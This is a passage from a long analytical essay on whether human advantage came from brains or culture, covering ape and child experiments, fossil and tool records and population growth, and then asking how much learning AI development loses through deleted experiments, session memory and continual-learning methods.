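Another way to compare evolution with a lifetime is to count the operations that nervous systems perform. Ajeya Cotra did this in a draft report on when AI might transform the world, using what she called biological anchors. Her lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ operations, which a human brain would perform in roughly 32 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Her evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems from the earliest animals to modern humans.

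The second number, 10⁴¹ operations, is so large because there have been so many animals. Over 600 million years, it averages about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a second, equivalent to five billion human brains running the whole time. Cotra used it to estimate how much computing power developers might need if they had to repeat evolution's search for intelligence. She gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Many people regard it as closer to an upper limit, since engineers can probably search more efficiently than natural selection did.

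The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times larger than the lifetime anchor, but this ratio doesn't measure how much useful learning was lost during evolution. Most activity in a nervous system serves perception and movement, and an animal may learn nothing new from it. When animals learn, millions of them learn the same things. Most animals also belonged to lineages that never led to humans, so their discoveries could not have reached our ancestors even if every parent had taught its young perfectly.

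The anchors do show how little information the genes gained from all this activity. If Kimura was right that higher animals gained around 100 million bits, evolution used about 10³³ operations per bit. A person who stores a billion bits over a lifetime uses about 10¹⁵ operations per bit. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the first figure divides the operations of every animal that ever lived by the bits gained in a single lineage. But even if a million lineages had each gained 100 million different bits, evolution would still have used about 10²⁷ operations per bit, a trillion times as many as a person.

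This supports Pope's view that lifetime learning gains information far more efficiently than natural selection does. It doesn't show how much useful learning culture could have preserved. If a million octopuses each learn to open a clam the same way, they use a million times as much computation as one octopus, but perfect teaching would still give their young only one way to open a clam.

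## What made humans different, and how suddenly it happened

Chimpanzees also learn quickly and copy one another, so fast learning alone can't explain why only humans developed farms and rockets. Humans must have had better brains, better ways of learning from other people, or both. Psychologists have looked for the difference by giving apes and children the same problems, while archaeologists have tried to date it from skulls and stone tools.

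### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have a special talent for absorbing culture, they should beat apes on social tasks but do no better than apes on physical ones. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach food. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a demonstrated solution.

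| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social tasks | About 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Although chimpanzees and children tied overall on the physical tasks, chimpanzees were better at following a reward when the experimenter moved its container, at adding quantities and at using the stick. Children were better at using a noise or a shape to work out where food was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues found the children well ahead in communication and in understanding other minds as well as in social learning, although The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes social learning as the only capacity in which they did better.

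These results fit Pope's argument, because the children's advantage lay in the skills that pass culture on. But the children were two years old, with years of brain development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. Their tie on reasoning about objects doesn't show that adult humans raised without culture would do no better than chimpanzees, and testing that directly would be unethical. The tests also favoured the children in some ways. The experimenter was human, and a child might do much worse at following a chimpanzee's gaze. The children also had a parent with them, though the parent was told not to help, and had been talking for about a year.

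Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), used a three-stage puzzle box to test whether groups could build one discovery on another. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Animals could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

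Eight groups of three- and four-year-olds had the box for two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children reached the third stage. Four groups of chimpanzees had it for 30 hours, and one of the 33 animals reached that stage. No capuchin monkey did so in 53 hours. Adding a trained demonstrator to four other chimpanzee groups made little difference.

The researchers counted 23 occasions on which one child taught another and 215 on which a child gave away a reward. They saw no such teaching or giving among the chimpanzees or capuchins. Children who received more of this help also tended to get further:

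| Stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly copied others' actions | Received gifts | Had none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires a combination of teaching, imitation and generosity. However, Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues pointed out in *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2019) that Dean's team had not measured how well children did alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues tested this in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children could reach the final stage without help. The puzzle-box experiment therefore shows that children can improve a solution step by step, but not that they can produce one that no child could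 have invented alone.

The rewards also differed. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* quotes the primatologist Victoria Horner, who wondered whether the children would have been so relaxed if they had been working for candy. Horner also thought that cumulative culture might exist in chimpanzees but be extremely rare, a possibility that thirty hours of testing with a box in captivity can't rule out.

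### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Some researchers doubt that apes copy techniques at all. They think each chimpanzee works out nut-cracking for itself, and its companions only draw its attention to the nuts and stones. They use the term "zone of latent solutions" for everything that any member of a species could work out in this way. If they are right, no ape tradition can exceed what one ape could invent. Two experiments published in March 2024 are evidence against this view.

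In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, an animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although both groups once broke off the lid and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 others learned the technique, all of whom had watched it succeed at least nine times. The order in which they learned followed the pattern of who had watched whom. However, one chimpanzee saw more than 400 successes and never learned.

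Bumblebees can do something similar. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. When the researchers paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators, five learned to open the box within about 13 hours of shared foraging.

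In both experiments, people invented the technique. The demonstrator bees wouldn't touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it. The results show that animals can learn a technique that none of their group would have found, but not that they would improve it. Copying is only half of what the threshold models in the discussion of Kulveit require. A bee's brain has only about a million neurons, so this kind of copying evidently doesn't need a large brain.

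Chimpanzees may also be slow to replace a technique that already works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which most chimpanzees kept using a laborious method after watching a quicker one. Most of those who saw an expert did switch once the researchers made the old method much more inefficient. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the opposing view of the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who argued from over 30 years of field studies that wild chimpanzees have built up their methods of cracking nuts and extracting honey and termites. Nobody saw this happen, however, and researchers infer it from differences between communities.

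Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that humans stand out because their culture can keep developing without limit, not because it accumulates changes or is copied accurately. They compared human culture with animal traditions and with other kinds of inheritance outside the genes, such as a parent's effects on its offspring. Several of these also accumulate changes, but they eventually run into limits. For example, young leafcutter ant queens have carried fungus from their mothers' nests for so many millions of years that it now differs genetically from wild fungus, but the ants have not kept developing new crafts.

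Thomas Morgan suspects that the cause is an ability to hold long plans with goals inside goals. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), he gives the example of making breakfast, where fetching the pots, measuring the ingredients and cooking are separate tasks, each with its own steps. The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. If an animal can choose among five actions at each step, it has 125 possible plans of three steps and 15,625 of six. A modest improvement in planning could therefore open up an enormous range of behaviour, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But each extra step multiplies the range by the same factor, so the growth would be steep but would not have to include a jump. Open-endedness is also mainly a description so far, because the fact that human culture hasn't stopped developing doesn't prove that it never will.

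### A scaled-up primate brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to a 2009 study by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. They dissolved brain tissue and counted the cell nuclei in a sample of the resulting liquid. The usual figure for chimpanzees, about 28 billion, is an estimate based on brain size.

Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain has about as many neurons as one should expect in a primate brain of its size. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent brain with the human total of 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms. Neuron density stays more constant across primate brains, and extending the primate pattern to a brain of 1.5 kilograms gives roughly the human number. She therefore calls the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain that needs no special explanation.

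Her work also supports Christiano's side of his argument with Yudkowsky about elephants. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's, but almost 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has fewer than 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans. This might explain why a bigger brain didn't give elephants human abilities. But a 2014 study estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, so the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation either.

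Geneticists have found some of the genetic changes that may have enlarged the cortex. The NOTCH2NL genes began as partial copies of an older gene. Two research groups reported in 2018 that these genes keep stem cells in the developing brain dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. Working versions seem to date from three or four million years ago, and chimpanzees have only broken ones. ARHGAP11B, a partial copy of a different gene, arose after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, the animals' normally smooth cortex grew larger and began to fold.

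A change in one gene can thus produce much more brain tissue, which fits the claim that a small biological difference had large effects. But nobody has shown that the change makes marmosets more intelligent, because the researchers ended the experiment before birth. Neanderthals also had both kinds of gene. If the dates are right, the NOTCH2NL genes had been active for over a million years before hominid brains began to grow quickly, so they didn't produce an immediate leap in anything archaeologists can measure.

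Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the growth of hominid brains into a talk on AI at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. Sutskever expected the practice of training ever larger models on ever more text to end, because there is only one internet, and was looking for a precedent for some other kind of scaling. The talk included a graph of brain mass against body mass, both on logarithmic scales. Most mammals lie along one line, but hominids lie along a steeper one. The slope is the exponent *b* in:

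brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*b*

An animal with twice the body mass of another has a brain about 68% heavier if *b* is 0.75, and almost three times as heavy if *b* is 1.5. Sutskever took the steeper line as a sign that evolution had once produced a different kind of scaling, so AI researchers might find one too.

The graph supports this only loosely. It compares brain size with body size, not with ability, and the hominid line follows a few related species over time as their brains grew much faster than their bodies. Herculano-Houzel's figures suggest that those brains still followed the ordinary primate pattern. Evolution appears to have made the same kind of brain much larger, which is closer to training a larger model than to discovering a new method.

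### Starving explorers and missing tools

People with full-sized brains can be helpless without the right knowledge. Joseph Henrich, whose model of population size came up earlier, argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with stories of stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two Royal Navy ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families lived by hunting seals, building snow houses and sewing warm clothes from skins. Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island from 1903 and learned these skills from the Inuit.

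Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that seem to have reduced the danger, but the explorers copied only part of the process. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

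The explorers evidently couldn't reinvent generations of local knowledge in the time they had. But Henrich's cases aren't controlled experiments. Franklin's men may already have been ill, and there were far too many of them to live off land that supported small hunting parties. Some castaways elsewhere did manage to feed themselves. The cases also show only that culture is necessary for human success, not that an ordinary ape brain, such as a chimpanzee's, could have used the same knowledge.

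Tasmania might be an example of a whole society losing knowledge. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Aboriginal groups. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in those from about the last 3,500 years. Tasmanians also seem to have stopped eating scaled fish. Henrich used his model to argue that the isolated population was too small to maintain difficult skills.

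Other researchers dispute almost every part of this. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that differences in hunter-gatherer toolkits reflect the risks of the local environment rather than population size. Some of the "missing" mainland tools may not have reached Tasmania before the sea cut it off. Tasmanians might have stopped making bone points because they no longer needed them, or stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave a better return. If so, these changes don't show that they failed to pass on their skills. The disappearance of bone tools is fairly well established, but Henrich's explanation for it is much less so.

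*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that brains and culture repeatedly changed each other, so the human advantage probably can't be divided into separate contributions from each. Cutting up food with stone flakes reduces the need for large teeth. A richer diet can support a smaller gut and leave more energy for the brain, and a better brain can then find more good food.

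Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking was essential to this process, since an ape with a human number of neurons would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating raw food. But hominid brains had been growing quickly for some time before fire use, which Key considers possible from 1.5 million years ago and certain only by 780,000 years ago. Raw meat and pounded roots may have supplied the energy for the first stages of that growth.

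### Three million years of skulls and stone tools

If brains and culture developed together, the fossil record should show whether they did so smoothly. In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, Weber (2023) fitted three straight lines to the brain volumes of 193 fossil skulls from the last seven million years. Brain volume grew by about 25 millilitres per million years until 2.1 million years ago, then by about 430 until around 113,000 years ago, and by about 1,760 after that.

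Even the fastest of these rates is only 0.04 millilitres per generation, about a drop, assuming 25 years to a generation. The method also fits straight lines that meet at corners, so it can't distinguish a sudden change of rate from a gradual one. The date of the second corner is particularly uncertain, with a standard error of 64,000 years.

Stone tools changed at a different time. The oldest known, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Toolmaking may have started with a small step. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that capuchins in Brazil make sharp-edged flakes by accident when they crack nuts. An early hominid might only have had to pick up such a flake and use it.

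Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when toolmaking first exceeded what an individual could invent. They counted the distinct steps in each method of making tools. For a baseline, they used the tools of living primates, flakes that people had struck at random, and the efforts of volunteers with no experience of working stone. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

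| Period | Steps in making a tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Far above at the top of the range |

Weber's fitted lines imply that average brain volume rose from about 460 to about 1,110 millilitres between 2.1 million and 600,000 years ago. In that time, the longest toolmaking sequence grew by only a step or so. Stone tools evidently didn't improve as much as brains grew, at least not straight away. This favours Pope's picture, in which brains grew steadily and culture later made use of the growth. Someone who believes in thresholds could equally say that brains had to reach a certain size first.

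The early tools also give some support to Pope's claim that traditions can last without growing. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, the first widespread stone industry, and found no gap long enough to suggest that hominids lost the knowledge of toolmaking. If they passed it on without a break, they kept the skill for over a million years while hardly adding to it. However, the record would look much the same if individuals had kept reinventing simple flakes.

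Other evidence points to a similar date for the change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first signs of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, well before our species flourished. People then began to make tools that are very hard to learn to make just by watching, such as stone-tipped spears. The nesting of goals that Morgan describes also seems to have deepened in stages. According to *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, striking an Oldowan flake involves four levels of goals and actions, while striking a late Acheulean one involves six, because the maker must first prepare the stone.

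Step counts are a limited measure of culture. Wood, hides and speech leave few traces, and a group could know far more about plants and animals than we can infer from its stone tools. Ranges also tend to widen as researchers examine more examples, so the jump from 7 to 18 could partly reflect which sites have survived. The period "after 600,000 years ago" covers about 24,000 generations, so a gradual change could look sudden. Weber remarks that computing progressed in many small steps over the past century, but an archaeologist 40,000 years from now would probably see a single leap.

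### The revolution that wasn't

Archaeologists once often described a "human revolution" 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, when cave paintings, ornaments and fine bone tools seemed to appear together. Richard Klein suggested that it happened because a genetic mutation had reorganised the brain. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky relied on an improvement of this kind when he cited artefacts as evidence for a threshold.

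Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had already attacked the idea in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), arguing that it came from looking mainly at Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought their skills with them. In Africa, the supposed signs of modern behaviour appear at different times and places over more than 200,000 years. People made blades and ground pigment long before they carved barbed bone points or traded over long distances. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans had developed modern behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents.

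Later discoveries have mostly lengthened the timetable further. Key puts barbed bone points at 800,000 years ago and wooden structures at 400,000 or earlier. The European record may still show a real acceleration, since growing populations could have made more art and kept more of their inventions. But a mutation 50,000 years ago is a poor explanation for behaviour that had been appearing in Africa since long before then.

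### The second jump

That leaves the objection from a reader of Pope's essay that the later rise of farming societies needs its own explanation.

In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer compiled estimates of world population over a million years, which show how large the second change was. The early figures are little better than educated guesses.

| Period | World population | Average time to double |
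|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 300,000 BC | 125,000 to 1 million | About 233,000 years |
| 300,000 to 10,000 BC | 1 million to 4 million | About 145,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | About 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 170 million to 900 million | About 750 years |
| 1800 to 1990 | 900 million to 5.3 billion | About 74 years |

Better brains can't explain the second jump. Weber's line reaches about 1,500 millilitres at the end of the last ice age, while people today average roughly 1,350, so brains have if anything shrunk since farming began. The jump therefore strengthens Pope's distinction between the abilities of a brain and those of a species. It fits his mechanism less well, because people had been passing on knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years before they farmed, and writing, which greatly reduced how much they forgot, appeared only about 5,000 years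 after farming.

Kremer's answer is that more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. If the growth rate of a population *P* is proportional to its size, then:

d*P*/d*t* = *cP*²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. This acceleration needs no new cause, and a graph of the growth looks flat for a long time before it rises steeply.

The equation only partly explains the growth that came with farming. If *c* had kept the value that fits the 290,000 years before 10,000 BC, the population would have needed about 94,000 years to grow from 4 million to 170 million, rather than the 10,000 it took. So unless the early estimates are badly wrong, something else made growth about nine times faster.

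Climate is a likely candidate. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was practically impossible during the last ice age, when the climate was dry, carbon dioxide levels were low, and conditions could change sharply within decades. After the ice age ended, people in the Middle East, China, the Americas and probably New Guinea took up farming independently within several thousand years. That would be a strange coincidence if farming had depended on one brilliant idea or a rare mutation. People everywhere probably already knew enough about plants to farm and were held back by the climate.

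The second jump therefore needs its own explanation, but a change in climate plus feedback between people and ideas may be enough. Neither is much evidence about what happens when somebody improves a mind. The objection is stronger against the idea that the human advantage came only from recovering lost learning. It is less of a problem for Kulveit's account, because he expects culture to keep producing new sources of advantage, and farming was a very large one.

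How sudden the human jump looks depends on what you measure. Once brains began to grow quickly, they took about a million years to double in size. Toolmaking sequences more than doubled in length within 600,000 years. Population went from doubling every 145,000 years to doubling every 1,850, but even the faster rate was only 0.04% a year, too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. Output per person hardly rose until about 1800 and has since increased more than tenfold.

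Soares's curves for airspeed and cargo capacity measure output, where the bend is sharpest. Yudkowsky's argument that minds don't get harder to improve relies on evidence from brains and early tools, which changed over hundreds of thousands of years. Comparing a chimpanzee with an astronaut combines all of these changes, which makes it easy to attribute to the brain a sudden jump that the economy produced much later.

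## Whether AI systems lose what they learn

Pope's argument requires that AI development wastes little of what its systems learn. But people do discard learning at several points when they build and use AI:

| Where learning is lost | What disappears | What preserves some of it |
|---|---|---|
| End of a session | Everything in the context window | Written memory files, training on saved conversations |
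| Pretraining a new model from scratch | The old model's weights | Distillation, synthetic data, the old training text and code |
| Research experiments | The trial models' weights | The finding, which researchers apply and sometimes publish |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of what the model worked out in failed attempts | Weight changes that make successful attempts more likely |

Unlike an octopus, which passes on almost nothing it learns, an AI model can pass on some of what it has learned through synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to train on. Developers can also copy a model's weights exactly, so its learning needn't end with the computer it runs on.

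### Experiments that end in deleted models

Pope doubted that OpenAI's tuning for GPT-4 had used as much computing power as the final training run. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimated how the company divided its spending in 2024. To the $3 billion training cost given in press reports, Epoch AI added an estimated $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion in research and development.

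It then priced the final runs of the models that OpenAI released over about a year. It estimated that GPT-4.5 had used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip for each hour. Round numbers from within those ranges give:

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $346 million

Together, the final runs made up only about a tenth of the R&D total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

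| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | All other R&D computing, compared with final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 times as much |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 times as much |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 times as much |

Pope's guess would be badly wrong if applied to these companies, but he was writing about one older model. The last column also includes basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as tuning. Spending overstates the computation that experiments use, because chips are idle more often between trial runs than during a final run.

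Newer accounts don't separate experiments from final training runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of it on training, research and internal use of its model, Claude. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between R&D and serving users.

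Even on the 2024 figures, AI systems are unlikely to be losing learning on the scale that Pope attributes to animals. If OpenAI could have spent its whole R&D budget on final training runs, those runs would have had about ten times as much computing power. A tenfold increase would matter a great deal to a developer, but it is only a ten-thousandth of the 100,000-fold advantage that Pope calculated for culture.

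Reusing the trial models would probably achieve much less than this. Many are small, and they were trained on the same kind of text as the final model, so their weights contain little that it won't learn anyway. Researchers run these experiments to learn things such as which mixture of code and prose produces the lowest error, and they keep those findings when they delete the weights.

Conclusions also spread between companies. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, close study of a rival's model and training on its outputs. Sometimes a company only needs to know that something can be done. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Of the three companies, MiniMax also spent the largest share on final runs. That would make sense if it saved on experiments by learning from others, but Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, and three companies are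 too few to establish it. Some learning must still be lost, because companies repeat failures that others have kept secret.

### What a new model inherits

Pope argued that losing old weights matters little because each leading model uses far more computing power than all its predecessors combined. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI concluded that its final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total R&D computing was still growing. If five models in a row used equal amounts, the first four would together have used four times as much as the fifth. That ratio is higher than Pope's formula allows, but still tiny next to the one he describes in animals.

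Developers also start from scratch less often than the names of their models suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek released several models between V3 and V4, including the reasoning model R1. The Decoder reports that all of them used the V3 design, and R1 began from V3's pretrained weights.

V4 had a new design, so DeepSeek had to pretrain it afresh. According to Kili Technology, this took more than 32 trillion tokens of text, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. The work of pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters that the model uses for each one. V4's larger version uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3 used 37 billion, so:

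(49 billion × 32 trillion) / (37 billion × 14.8 trillion) ≈ 2.9

V3's pretraining was therefore equivalent to about 35% of V4's. If DeepSeek could have transferred everything V3 had learned perfectly, it would have saved about a third of V4's pretraining.

Distillation already transfers some of what a model learns after pretraining. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models separately and then distilled ten teachers into one model. Distillation can also work better than reinforcement learning. In an experiment that DeepSeek published with R1 in 2025, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition after extensive reinforcement learning. When researchers instead trained the same model on R1's written solutions, it solved about 73%.

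Training a model on another model's outputs can also lose information. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model trains only on text from the one before, rare words and unusual cases gradually disappear. Developers can limit this loss by keeping human text in the training data and filtering what the models write. Unlike people who learn a story by word of mouth, developers can return to the original text.

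Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely. A model may write 50,000 tokens on a problem and then receive only a verdict of right or wrong, which conveys at most one bit. A useful insight in a failed attempt can be lost along with the mistakes, and training makes every step of a successful attempt somewhat more likely, including steps that didn't help. Reinforcement learning is probably the most wasteful part of training, but each new attempt starts from weights that hold whatever the model retained from earlier ones.

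### Learning that ends with the session

Kulveit's forgetful chatbot is an example of learning lost outside training runs. If the same thing happens in billions of conversations, AI companies might have a much larger overhang than the one Pope looked for.

Google's traffic gives an idea of how much passes through these sessions. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. This is about 107 trillion tokens a day, or more than three times the text in DeepSeek V4's pretraining. Over a year it comes to:

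(3.2 quadrillion × 12) / 32 trillion = 1,200 pretraining datasets

The total has probably grown since. Google's model APIs, which developers use to connect their own software to its models, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion a minute by October, or about 46 trillion a day through the APIs alone.

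Nobody learns anything from most of these tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, attributes a significant portion of the volume to routine queries in Google's search engine and office software. Many people ask the same questions, and the model generates many of the tokens itself from information it already has. Other tokens contain facts useful to only one person, such as the time of a dentist's appointment.

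Software that works in many steps also rereads the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of computer code and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. If it rereads everything at every step, it processes about 2.2 million tokens, although the session contains only 70,000 distinct tokens. Counting each rereading makes the session look over 30 times as informative as it is.

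The table shows how many datasets' worth of new knowledge a year of traffic would contain, for different guesses about the share of tokens that teach something new.

| Share of tokens with new, useful knowledge | Equivalent number of pretraining datasets per year |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1,200 |
| One in 1,000 | 1.2 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.12 |
| One in a million | 0.0012 |

Even the ratio in the top row is about a millionth of Pope's, which is more than a billion brain updates to one genetic update. Pope supposed that culture preserves one ten-thousandth of learning. If the same share of tokens is useful, a year of Google's traffic would increase a pretraining dataset by only 12%.

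The number of tokens can still understate their value, just as the number of bits did for genes and culture. The internet has millions of pages about accounting but very little about how a particular hospital corrects a rejected insurance claim, or which of six plausible repairs worked. An AI system that does such jobs every day sees information that nobody has written down elsewhere. If people learn most of their useful skills at work, the small part of this traffic that contains such information would be very valuable.

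Developers already recover some of what AI systems learn in use. Several train on consumers' conversations unless the users object, so the next model can benefit from them. Business customers generally don't allow this, because their conversations contain secrets. Much of the most valuable experience is therefore lost for legal and commercial reasons, which a better learning algorithm would not remove.

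### If every copy learned from all the others

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models had not transformed office work mainly because they could not learn on the job. He compared their users to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes notes for the next. No student could play Charlie Parker at the first attempt just from reading the notes, however good they were.

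Patel thought solving this problem could have sudden consequences. Copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, which human workers can't do. One model might soon know how to do almost every job, and Patel thought it might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

If 100,000 copies of a model each do a day's work and share what they learn, the model gains 400 working years of experience per day, assuming 250 working days a year. If an equipment fault turns up once in 10,000 working days, a technician would expect to see it about once in a 40-year career, whereas the copies would together see it about ten times a day. But most of the 400 years would be repetition of tasks such as filling in the same form, which would teach the model very little, so the large gains from pooling would come from rare problems.

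Patel expected some warning of the change. He predicted that a faulty version of continual learning would appear well before one that learned as people do, because companies have good commercial reasons to release new methods early. This is Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions of a technology, applied to memory.

A partial version of continual learning pooled across many users already existed when Patel wrote, or soon afterwards. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a programming editor, described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor rewarded it for suggestions that users accepted, penalised it for those they rejected, and released updated versions throughout the day. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. However, Cursor had an immediate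 and reliable signal of success for one narrow task, which a model that manages a department would not have.

Gradual improvements in memory would give people warning, but the effects could still be abrupt. If AI systems' memories became just reliable enough to build on, the systems could cross a threshold like the one in the simple model of cultural knowledge. Patel's reply is therefore a stronger reason to expect early signs than to expect smooth progress.

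### Continual learning in late 2026

The most widely available method is to let a model keep notes, which doesn't change its weights. Anthropic sells a service that runs agents for other companies, and in May 2026 it added a feature called "dreaming". SiliconANGLE (2026) describes this as a scheduled process in which agents review earlier sessions, look for patterns and store useful memories.

Anthropic's customers report large gains from agents with memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that agents at the legal technology company Harvey completed tasks about six times as often in the company's own tests, partly because they remembered how to deal with awkward file types. They must have been completing at most about one task in six before, so memory may mainly have removed a few recurring obstacles. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that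 the Japanese company Rakuten cut errors at the first attempt by 97%. Neither result comes from a controlled experiment. Rakuten's agents kept their memories within its own workspace, so what they learned didn't reach Anthropic's other customers.

A model that relies on notes has to find the right ones, fit them in its context window and understand them. Changing the model's weights instead would avoid this, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines as getting worse at old tasks while learning new ones. This happens because new learning alters the same weights that store what the model learned before.

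Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose a remedy that alternates between two phases. While "awake", a model takes in text and holds new information in parts that change quickly. During "sleep", it takes in little or nothing new and does the following:

1. It activates some unused parameters, which gives the new knowledge a place of its own.
2. It distils the recent information from the fast-changing parts into these more stable ones.
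3. It generates practice material that mixes new and old knowledge, and trains on it.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* summarises results Google published in October 2026. Models learned to translate unfamiliar languages, one after another. Ordinary further training made them forget the earlier languages, but with the sleep method their performance on those languages barely declined. The sleep method also worked better than further training for absorbing facts from documents. People still set the rules for how the model learns.

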